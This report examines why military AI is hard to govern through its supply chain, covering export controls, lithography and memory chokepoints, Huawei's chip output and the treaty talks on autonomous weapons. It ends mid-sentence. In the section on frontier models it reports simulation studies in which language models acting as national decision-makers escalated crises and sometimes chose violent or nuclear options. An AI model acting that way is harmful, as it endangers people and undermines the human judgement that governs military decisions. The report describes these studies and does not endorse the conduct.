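# Chips, Computing Power and Copied Models: Why Military AI Is Hard to Control Through Its Supply Chain

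## What military AI is made of and what regulating it means

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces develop or use. It includes software that lets a drone recognise a tank, programs that sort intelligence reports and, increasingly, the same large language models that civilians use for writing and programming. Governments can try to limit military AI by agreeing on what their forces may build and do, or by denying rivals the means to build it. Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep the most advanced AI from China by restricting exports of the chips used to train it.

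In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) define military AI as any AI system that a state's armed forces, such as the US forces or China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), develop, operate or use. The definition depends on who develops or uses the system, so the software can be identical to a civilian product. A program that finds cars in aerial photographs becomes military AI when an army runs it on pictures from a reconnaissance drone.

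Technology with both civilian and military uses is called dual-use, and AI is an extreme case. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, liken it to electricity or the internal combustion engine, and contrast it with discrete weapons such as submarines. The Ploughshares Monitor's *The dilemma of dual-use AI* (2023) reports that a model scientists use to discover drugs proposed 40,000 possible biochemical weapons in six hours. Technology used to pass from military to civilian use, as GPS did, but most advances in AI now come from commercial firms whose developers are not thinking about war when they design a product.

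### Where the software runs

For anyone who hopes to control military AI through hardware, the useful way to divide it is by the machine it runs on.

The part of military AI closest to the fighting is the recognition and navigation software inside a weapon. Recognition software labels what the camera picks up. Navigation software keeps a drone or missile on course, which matters most when the enemy jams its radio link. Both run on an on-board chip, which has to be small and low-power because the weapon carries both the chip and its battery. Some weapons are also autonomous, meaning that they identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, according to the UN guidance cited in Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

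Intelligence and decision-support systems run on servers in a military building or a commercial cloud. The Ploughshares Monitor reports that Ukraine's armed forces use computer vision to scan drone and video footage, track Russian troop movements and identify suspected war criminals. Defence contractors also sell command software that automatically assigns tasks to drones and proposes "kill chains", the sequences of steps from finding a target to striking it. The Pentagon's plan for linking its forces, Joint All-Domain Command and Control, has three parts: sense, make sense, and act. AI is used mainly in the second part, to organise and analyse incoming information so that a commander can decide faster. Fujimoto and Benz point out that the plan also includes work to bring in nuclear command and communications.

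Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, have the greatest hardware needs. Their developers train them in large data centres, on thousands of specialised chips running for weeks at a time. Defence contractors have formed partnerships with the AI companies that make these models, and Fujimoto and Benz expect armed forces to add them to the tools they already have. This worries them, and they cite an experiment by Rivera and colleagues (2024) in which five off-the-shelf language models played national decision-makers in simulated crises. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. Xu and colleagues (2025) found similar behaviour in twelve newer models. Simulations are very different from real military command, but results like these explain why proposals to regulate military AI cover more than drones.

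These groups overlap. A frontier model can help run a decision-support system, and engineers can shrink a large model enough to run on a vehicle's computer. An observer who knows what hardware produced a model therefore knows little about what hardware will run it.

### Training, inference and weights

To make a model, a developer needs chips, data, algorithms (the methods by which the model learns) and skilled people. The result is a file of numbers called the model weights.

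A model is a long chain of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out random. In training, the developer feeds in an example, such as a picture of a truck or a sentence with the next word hidden, and the chips compute the model's guess. They measure how wrong the guess was, work out how a small change to each weight would reduce the error, and apply those changes. After an enormous number of rounds, the guesses are good and the developer freezes the weights. Using the finished model is called inference. The chips take a new picture or question and run the calculations with the weights fixed to produce an answer.

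The two jobs differ greatly in size. Engineers measure computing power, or compute, in arithmetic operations, and for language models they have a rule of thumb. Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Inference takes about 2 × *N* operations for each token. Take a model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training data:

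- Training: 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.
- One answer of 1,000 tokens: 2 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 1,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations.

The training run takes as much arithmetic as 45 billion such answers. Inference adds up when millions of people use a model or an AI agent works on a task for hours. A company serving the public may need whole data centres for it, but an army unit that wants one working copy does not. At two bytes per weight, the file in this example takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a handful of data-centre chips. Anyone who has the file can run the model.

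Lamberth and Scharre conclude from this asymmetry that government controls on compute are most effective at the training stage. They argue that compute becomes a far weaker point of control once a trained model is in circulation.

### Arms control, non-proliferation and export control

People use these three terms loosely, and a chip restriction can pass for any of them. They differ in whose consent they need.

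| | Who agrees | Who has to comply | What the limit covers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms control | States that accept restraint on themselves, often rivals | The same states and their armed forces | Development, possession or use of a weapon | New START, which capped US and Russian nuclear warheads until it expired in February 2026 |
| Non-proliferation | States that have a technology and states that lack it | Those that lack it, which forgo it, and suppliers, which must not pass it on | Access to the technology behind a weapon | The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |
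| Export control | One government, alone or in step with allies | Companies and people within reach of its law | Listed goods, software and knowledge that leave the country | US rules on AI chips for China |

The categories partly overlap. Lamberth and Scharre define arms control broadly enough to include non-proliferation, which they treat as the form that applies earliest, before a state has the technology. The bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, by contrast, forbid the weapons but not the underlying technology. Several governments can also coordinate their export controls. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, for example, limit exports of certain classes of missile under an informal arrangement rather than a treaty.

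The distinction between limiting a weapon and limiting its technology matters a good deal for AI. Lamberth and Scharre doubt that any regime could "bottle up" something so widely available, and they compare a promise of "no AI" to nineteenth-century states promising not to industrialise. Those states did restrict particular products of industry, such as exploding bullets and poison gas, with mixed success. Fujimoto and Benz similarly define military AI arms control to cover only applications that pose substantial risks to public safety, strategic deterrence or the global balance of power.

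Export control differs from other kinds of regulation because its target has agreed to nothing. If a restricted American chip turns up in a Chinese military laboratory, someone has probably broken US law, but China has not broken an agreement. China is also free to design its own chips and has no obligation to let the United States inspect them. Export controls may slow a rival down, but they give neither side any assurance about what the other is doing, and that assurance is most of what states seek from arms control.

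### Where the international talks stand

The longest-running talks cover only autonomous weapons. They take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. As Løvold (2026) explains in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, the convention serves as a framework for separate protocols. There are five so far, each covering one category of weapon, such as blinding lasers, and the newest dates from 2003. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single government can block any decision.

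In October 2026 seven members, among them Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating a sixth protocol, on autonomous weapons, within a year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, suggested a 2028 deadline. Later that month the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution in favour of moving to negotiations (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against it. The General Assembly has passed non-binding resolutions on autonomous weapons since 2023 and on military AI more widely since 2024.

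The convention's review conference met from 16 November and ended in the early hours of the 21st without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the text through the last night. He favours a treaty and relies partly on what delegates told him, but the changes are plain from the draft's wording. At about two in the morning, states were still to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone, after Russia reportedly objected to both. An expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to write the instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it binds them. According to Jurist, the United States prefers voluntary norms, and Russia holds that existing humanitarian law already covers the technology.

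Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the failure to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (ICRC, 2026). The result is a small advance, because in September the experts had agreed only on a "set of elements" for a possible instrument and now they have to draft one, though every member still holds a veto. Support for binding rules is also not quite as wide as the vote in New York suggests. That resolution concerned "an instrument" but did not specify its legal force. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts 98 states in favour of a binding one, but Jurist's description of the same tally includes states that are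 merely open to it.

Other forums cover more of military AI but have weaker requirements for participants. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in 2023, with later meetings in Seoul and in A Coruña, Spain. Governments at these summits endorse non-binding texts. At the first summit, the United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a list of good practices such as testing systems and training the people who operate them. More than fifty states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. When the declaration was new, Lamberth and Scharre thought that American policy statements like it would not constrain other countries but might shape their views of how armed forces should use AI.

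The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, have also begun to deal with each other directly. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Two months later, after the presidents met in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. His remarks, in Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), leave the scope open, because he spoke at one point of "any military decisions" and at another of a "major military operation", which would cover far fewer decisions. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes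 in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. In the same interview, Bessent discussed which Nvidia chips China may buy under licence, but he treated chip sales and the military understanding as separate matters, which they legally are.

Diplomats in all these talks want to limit conduct, such as a weapon choosing its own target or an attack that no human ordered. This conduct depends on software, which outsiders cannot see. Lamberth and Scharre observe that a "smart" weapon may look just like a "dumb" one of the same type, and that its owner can change the program after the inspectors have left. Most of what goes into the software is just as hard to track. Data, algorithms and finished weights travel as files, and skilled people can change employers or countries. But a government has some hope of counting data-centre chips, because they are physical objects from very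 few manufacturers and a large training run needs thousands of them in one place. Counting them does not show whether they are training a translation program or a targeting system, however, and the drone that finally carries the software has no data-centre chip on board.

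## How AI chips are made and where supply can be cut off

Companies in five countries help make an AI chip such as Nvidia's Blackwell, which went on sale in late 2024. Nvidia designs it in the United States. A Taiwanese company manufactures it with Dutch, Japanese and American machines and joins it to memory chips that come mostly from South Korea. If only one firm can perform a step, the government with authority over that firm can block production of the chip. Export controls rely on such chokepoints, some of which are much harder to get around than others.

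### From design to server

Nvidia's engineers first work out what the chip should compute and how its parts should exchange data. They then use electronic design automation (EDA) software to turn the plan into a layout of billions of transistors, the microscopic switches that do the arithmetic, and to simulate the result before it is manufactured. Three suppliers sell most of this software: Synopsys and Cadence, which are American, and Siemens EDA, the American-based subsidiary of a German group. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, plans to do without American components and software. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that EDA is the harder part of that plan because Huawei has to start almost from scratch, while the existing tools contain models of factory processes based on decades of industrial experience.

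Chip design is easier to enter. Broadcom designs AI chips for Google, and Cambricon, Baidu and Alibaba design their own in China. But catching up with Nvidia is hard. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, assumes in its 2026 estimates that Nvidia takes 52% of the world's high-bandwidth memory, which gives a rough idea of its share of the AI chip market. Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. So even a rich and capable challenger is about four years behind, and its programming tools, first released in 2018, also lag Nvidia's by years.

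The factory, or fab, builds the circuit on a disc of silicon called a wafer, one layer at a time. For each layer, machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, project a pattern onto it, etch the pattern into the material underneath and deposit new material on top. The projection step, called lithography, largely determines how small the transistors can be. The best older lithography machines use deep ultraviolet light (DUV) with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. The newest use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) at 13.5 nanometres, which they produce by firing lasers at droplets of tin. Less than 1% of that light reaches the wafer.

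One Dutch company, ASML, makes every EUV lithography machine on the market. In DUV lithography it has two smaller Japanese competitors, Nikon and Canon. The leaders in etching, deposition and inspection are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Lithography is probably the hardest step in the chain to replace. Epoch AI does not expect China to produce its own advanced machines until after 2030, and *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that new ways of manufacturing chips have historically taken decades to mature.

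Nvidia owns no chip factories, or fabs. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes its processors and took a record 72.5% of contract chipmakers' revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% and SMIC, China's largest, had 5.4%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). These shares understate TSMC's dominance in AI chips because they include simple chips. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from CNAS, another Washington think tank, puts TSMC's share of the most advanced chips at roughly 90%. Even TSMC needs two to four years, and sometimes longer, to build a new fab. SMIC has been in business since 2000 and still fits only half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does.

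With ordinary memory, a processor this fast would spend much of its time waiting for data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips placed right beside the processor and connected to it by thousands of tiny wires. In the second quarter of 2026, the South Korean companies SK hynix and Samsung had about 50% and 33% of HBM revenue, and the American company Micron had about 18% (EconoTimes, *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%*, 2026). Samsung may have moved ahead in the third quarter, according to an estimate by the investment bank Bernstein (권, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, 2026). Which Korean firm leads hardly matters for cutting off supply. More than twenty companies made significant amounts of computer memory in the 1990s, and CNAS counts three main ones today. Chinese producers are two generations behind in HBM. Epoch AI expects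 Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei, down from 73 times in 2026.

Packaging joins a chip's parts. A Blackwell chip has two large processor dies (single pieces of silicon) and eight stacks of HBM, all mounted on a base with dense copper wiring. Nearly every major AI chip goes through a TSMC packaging process called CoWoS. CoWoS capacity was the industry's tightest bottleneck in 2023, but TSMC has expanded it a good deal since. China is strong at this step. JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades, and export controls don't cover most of the tools for bonding dies together.

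Other manufacturers then build the finished chips into servers and racks. Nvidia's standard rack links 72 chips. Supermicro in the United States, Foxconn in Taiwan, and Lenovo and Inspur in China all sell such systems, so a ban at this step would achieve little.

Making AI chips alone requires a country to master every step, so another government can prevent it by cutting off access to a single step that the country cannot replace. The best candidates in 2026 are extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, the advanced chip factories that use them, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

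### Four properties of compute, tested against military use

The best-known argument for governing AI through its hardware is based on this industry. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or trained models because outsiders can detect it, suppliers can deny people access to it, regulators can measure how much of it someone has, and very few firms produce it. They were writing about AI in general, but armed forces are a harder case.

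The chips for a large training run draw a great deal of electricity and need cooling equipment that can be seen from above, which helps with detection. For *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) bought satellite images of Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia and counted the cooling units on and around the buildings. They used the type and size of the units to work out how much heat the site can shed, and therefore how much power the computers can draw. From the power and Huawei's sales record, they then worked out which chips are probably inside. They estimated the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, meaning the computing speed of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

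An analyst with commercial pictures can therefore find such a site and judge its size to within a factor of about two. Horinger probably serves many kinds of customer, and the pictures would not show whether the PLA is one of them. A few servers running a finished decision-support model for a headquarters would not stand out. CSIS adds that China could hide even large clusters inside aluminium smelters or industrial parks near hydroelectric dams, where heavy power use attracts no attention.

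Suppliers can refuse to ship chips to an army, but this works poorly when the army can use what civilians have made with the same chips. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) describes a study of thousands of Chinese military procurement documents, in which models from the Chinese company DeepSeek appear repeatedly. DeepSeek trains on American hardware. To keep that hardware from benefiting the PLA, a government would also have to keep it from DeepSeek, and eventually from the whole Chinese AI industry. Export controls with a military purpose therefore tend to expand to cover a whole country.

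Regulators can count chips and arithmetic operations accurately. These counts give some indication of a general-purpose model's ability, but they are a poor guide to military value. According to Bresnick, the PLA needs advanced chips to fuse data from many sensors, to train and run language models and to support commanders' decisions. Computer vision, which includes much of the software that recognises targets, does not necessarily need them. A limit based on arithmetic operations could therefore cover a chatbot but not a program that identifies tanks.

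Supply is concentrated for data-centre chips, but many on-board chips can be made with older manufacturing processes, in which Chinese firms are increasingly competitive. Sastry and colleagues use the term "AI chips" only for high-end data-centre chips, and they recommend that governments leave small-scale computing alone, partly to protect privacy. They acknowledge that specialised military AI running on little compute will probably need some other form of control.

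Their argument therefore survives only for the part of military AI that depends on frontier models and large data centres.

### Controls on chipmaking equipment

A ban on finished chips does little in the long run if the buyer can make its own, so the United States also restricts the machines that make them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2026), the Commerce Department began requiring licences in October 2022 for equipment that Chinese fabs could use to make advanced chips, and in December 2024 added China-wide controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), advanced packaging equipment, and tools that work for both old and new generations of chip.

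American law alone could not cut off China's supply of chipmaking equipment. The United States makes no advanced lithography machines, and Japan's Tokyo Electron competes with American suppliers of other equipment. Under a purely American ban, Chinese customers would have bought from Japan and from ASML in the Netherlands. Washington therefore negotiated with both governments. In 2023, Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of technology, and the Netherlands did the same for ASML's more advanced DUV machines. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China.

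The Commerce Department also extended its controls to more foreign-made machines. US rules normally cover such a machine only if controlled American content exceeds a set share of its value, often 25%. In October 2023 the department cut that share to zero for advanced lithography machines, a change aimed at ASML. Since December 2024, a single American chip inside a chipmaking machine can be enough to bring it under US rules. Countries whose own rules match American policy are exempt from this change, which gives allies a reason to adopt similar controls.

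Trade figures suggest that all this has had more effect on which machines China buys than on how many. Direct US exports of chipmaking equipment to China fell from a peak of $6.8 billion in 2021 to $2.3 billion in 2025. China's imports of it from all countries rose from $34.7 billion in 2022 to $50.4 billion in 2025, as imports grew from Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore and Malaysia, among others. Some of that equipment may also be American, because the US figure excludes what American companies sell from third countries.

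Much trade with China in chipmaking equipment remains legal. ASML may still sell its older DUV machines there. It may also service the more advanced ones already in China, and supply spare parts and software updates, if the Dutch government grants a licence. Lithography machines need maintenance throughout their lives, so the supplier keeps some control over them long after the sale. The strictest American equipment rules of December 2024 apply to only 16 named Chinese entities. CXMT, which leads China's effort to make HBM, is not on the Commerce Department's list of restricted firms and can buy American equipment. A smaller memory maker, XMC, is on the list but has an exception that applies to no other company. Dutch and Japanese law generally does not require a second licence when a buyer in another country sends a machine on to China.

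Some equipment also arrives illegally. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million over 56 unlawful shipments to SMIC through a South Korean subsidiary.

Members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026 to close several of these gaps. The bill would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced equipment in China, after which the Commerce Department would have to impose American rules on their machines. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Dutch foreign ministry objects above all to the bill's reach beyond American borders. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), published in a Chinese state newspaper, cites Reuters and Bloomberg reports that the Dutch trade minister told parliament in late November he was working with Germany,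 France and the European Commission to stop the bill, and would consider countermeasures if it passed.

Money is part of the objection. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, and ASML expects about 20% in 2026. The dispute also shows that the United States can use the chokepoint, which is in the Netherlands, only as long as the Dutch government cooperates or gives in.

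### China's chips at the end of 2026

Without EUV machines, SMIC has pushed its DUV machines further than most experts thought possible. It splits a fine pattern into several coarser ones and exposes the wafer several times, a technique called multi-patterning. SMIC reached 7-nanometre chips this way in 2022. The nanometre figures are names for chip generations and no longer measure any part of the chip. Each extra exposure slows production and adds a chance of error. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than a 5-nanometre equivalent this decade, while TSMC aims for 1.4 nanometres in 2029.

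Defects explain much of the cost of this method. If they fall evenly across a wafer, the share of dies that work is about e^(−*D* × *A*), where *D* is the number of defects per square millimetre and *A* is the area of the die in square millimetres. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip, with 70% of dies working. At the same defect rate, only 12% of dies as large as Nvidia's, about 800 square millimetres, would work. Huawei reduced the dies in its main AI chip from about 665 square millimetres in 2025 to about 400 in 2026, probably for this reason. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, the change would raise the share that work from 18% to 35%.

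Memory is an even tighter limit. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly double the 800,000 of 2025, and breaks the number down by the source of their memory:

| Chip | Estimated production, 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory than HBM, which Chinese factories can supply |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Korean HBM from a stockpile, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
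| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM from CXMT and XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

Epoch AI stresses that the smuggling figures are speculative, because they rest on unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue. The larger point does not depend on them. Only about one Ascend in six has Chinese HBM, and the foreign stockpile should run out during 2026. But CXMT's HBM production could grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028, according to industry estimates that Epoch AI uses.

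Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips in the same year. Each is also much faster than Huawei's, so the gap in computing power is far wider than the gap in numbers. Nvidia's chips would equal 23 million H100s and Huawei's 880,000, less than 4% of Nvidia's total. If Huawei could use only Chinese HBM, its output would be around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by linking more of them. One of its systems joins 384 chips, and another, due at the end of 2026, joins 8,192. It is unclear how well the larger system performs, because Huawei has not published figures showing how fast distant chips can exchange data.

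The same gap is visible at Horinger, whose 81,000 H100-equivalents are about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese data-centre regions and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at its own site in the same region as Horinger, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). At half an H100 each, 160,000 chips would roughly equal Horinger's current capacity and use half of Huawei's estimated 2026 production of that model.

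CSIS reported that Huawei was testing a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, with 5-nanometre production planned for 2026 and volume production for 2027. Epoch AI later forecast no such production before 2030, which would mean the plan has slipped by years. Huawei's fallback is to stack two layers of processor circuits. It is trying this in phones first and does not intend to use it in an Ascend AI chip until 2030, about two years after Nvidia is due to ship stacked chips with much finer transistors.

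### Holding China back or speeding it up

These figures are the main evidence that the controls work. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, conclude that export controls restrict what Huawei most needs to grow. Huawei got round the rules for a while, which provides something close to a test of whether it would be behind even without them. In 2024 it used a front company to buy about $500 million worth of wafers from TSMC, and Chinese firms stockpiled some 13 million stacks of HBM before the ban took effect. Engineers who took apart Huawei's best chip of 2025 found TSMC's dies and Korean memory inside. Huawei evidently could design a chip for the world's best factories, but it has since lacked access to them.

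The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* claims that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI's numbers support this only if one counts just the Ascend chips with Chinese HBM, in which case Nvidia's output in 2026 is nearly 200 times Huawei's. With chips using other memory sources included, the gap is about 25-fold, so the claim does not hold.

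Others argue that controls push China to build what it used to buy. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October 2026 that the MATCH Act would speed up the development of competing Chinese technology (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). He has sales to protect, but there is also independent evidence. China now requires fabs that expand to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese suppliers. CXMT raised $8.6 billion on the Shanghai stock exchange in July 2026, and SMIC's revenue grew by 20% in a single quarter. Chinese chips already run popular models and are starting to train them, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. The start-up Zhipu has released a model trained on domestic chips, and the delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech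 Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines Meituan's claim.

This second view is weakened by the timing of China's plan to lead the world in chips by 2030, which it adopted in 2014, years before the controls. Bresnick argues that Beijing expects the United States to cut it off at any moment and will keep subsidising its industry whatever Washington does. This argument is persuasive about the government but less so about Chinese companies, which still choose Nvidia's chips when they can get them. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, failed to complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Without restrictions on Nvidia's chips, Huawei would have fewer customers and less of the feedback that improves its software.

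So the two effects come largely from different controls. Limits on finished chips create demand for Huawei's products, while limits on equipment and HBM hold down the supply. Supply currently limits Huawei's sales. In September 2026 Huawei postponed selling its AI chips worldwide because it could not meet demand at home, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). If CXMT's expansion goes to plan, the memory shortage will ease first, leaving lithography as the main constraint on Huawei's production.

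A country's total computing power is a poor measure of what its army can do. CSIS makes a similar point about AI companies, arguing that China doesn't need as much compute as the United States, only enough in one place for one laboratory to keep up. Training the model with 70 billion weights takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, and an H100 performs up to 989 trillion operations a second at the precision common in training. If the chips at Horinger reached a third of their rated speed, they would complete that run in under three days. A run a hundred times larger would occupy the whole site for nine months. DeepSeek's trouble with R2 suggests that both estimates are optimistic, but the larger run would still take about a hundred times as long. Bresnick calls export controls a delaying tactic that gives the Pentagon time. They do delay the largest models, but they delay a model of the smaller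 size very little.

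## How US export controls on AI chips work

An American company needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, to sell a powerful AI chip to China. From October 2022 until January 2026, the bureau's policy was to refuse these licences. It now considers applications for some chips case by case. American rules also apply to chips that never enter the United States and, since November 2026, to many that Chinese companies only rent.

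### From the control list to the licence

The bureau administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover dual-use goods, software and technology. The regulations include a list of controlled items, with AI chips under entry 3A090 and computers containing them under 4A090. To determine whether it needs a licence, an exporter has to work out whether the regulations apply to its product, which entry describes it, where the product is going, and who will use it for what.

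The regulations also specify whether officials should review each kind of license application under a presumption of approval, under a presumption of denial, or case by case. The bureau can open or close a market by changing this policy, without changing the control list.

Most of Nvidia's chips come from a factory in Taiwan, and many go straight to customers in other countries. The US controls them through the foreign direct product rule. A product made abroad falls under US export regulations if it results directly from certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a factory whose major equipment does. An AI chip must also match the control list and be going to a destination or buyer that the rule covers. Every advanced chip factory uses American machines, so the rule can apply to practically any AI chip, including Chinese ones. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security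 warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break US law, because they were probably designed or made with American technology and without a licence.

Other controls depend on the buyer. The Entity List names companies, institutes and universities that the US government considers a threat to its security or foreign policy. Huawei has been on it since 2019, and suppliers need a licence to send it even many ordinary goods. The military end-user rules also cover unlisted buyers, requiring a licence when an exporter knows that certain goods are for an army or for a company that supports one. The law firm guide *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (Morgan Lewis, 2026) notes that "knowledge" includes being aware that this is highly probable, so an exporter cannot protect itself by ignoring warning signs.

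### Why the bureau began to measure chips

Before October 2022, Washington relied mainly on these buyer-based controls to keep AI chips from the PLA. A listed institute can get around them by buying through a subsidiary, a reseller or a new company. In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security tried to close part of this gap by extending the controls to companies at least half owned by listed ones. It suspended the extension that November, after a trade truce with China (Bureau of Industry and Security, *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2025).

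Even with better lists, no exporter could track whether the PLA was using models that civilian companies had trained. The October 2022 rules therefore required a licence to export any chip above a certain performance level to anyone in China. Officials no longer had to prove what a buyer intended, but the rules now covered civilian buyers too. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's objection that the rules were too broad and that foreign suppliers, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that it intended the controls to be as focused as possible. It told others, who had asked for more consultation or a later start, that national security had required it to act quickly. A six-month delay, for example, would have let Chinese buyers stockpile chips.

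### Scoring a chip

A rule about performance needs a measure of performance. The regulations use a score called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × *L*

MacTOPS is how many trillions of multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform per second, and *L* is the length in bits of the numbers it handles. The formula includes a factor of 2 because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. The result is therefore the speed on the data sheet, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length. If a chip handles several lengths, the highest result counts.

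Multiplying speed by bit length makes different number formats comparable. An H100 handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, so both give nearly the same score. Data sheets often list a doubled speed for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips zeros, but the regulations use the ordinary "dense" speed, which for the H100 is 989 trillion operations a second at 16 bits.

The 2022 rules controlled chips that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100, then its most widely used data-centre chip, met both conditions, with a TPP of 312 × 16 = 4,992 and a connection speed of 600 gigabytes a second. Within about a month, Nvidia had a version for China called the A800. It had the same TPP but a connection speed of 400 gigabytes a second, so Nvidia could legally sell it without a licence. The H800, a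 similar version of the H100, followed in 2023.

Slower connections matter when thousands of chips work on one model, because the chips have to keep exchanging results. But the bureau had restricted connection speed, which was the feature that Chinese companies could most easily do without. Engineers can partly work around the delay, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

In October 2023 it dropped the connection speed and added a second measure, performance density:

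Performance density = TPP ÷ *A*

Here *A* is the area in square millimetres of the chip's processor dies, if they use modern transistors. Without this measure, a manufacturer could sell several small chips that each stay below the TPP limit but together do the work of a large one. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a trade law firm's summary, describes the revision as closing loopholes. It made the A800 and H800 subject to licence. A data-centre chip now needs one for China in these cases, though for some weaker chips the exporter may be able to notify the bureau in advance instead:

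| TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 or more |
| 1,600 to just under 2,400 | 3.2 or more |

The controls exempt chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres and have a total processing performance (TPP) below 4,800, so most processors small enough for a drone are exempt.

Three Nvidia chips show how the limits work. All use a die of about 814 square millimetres:

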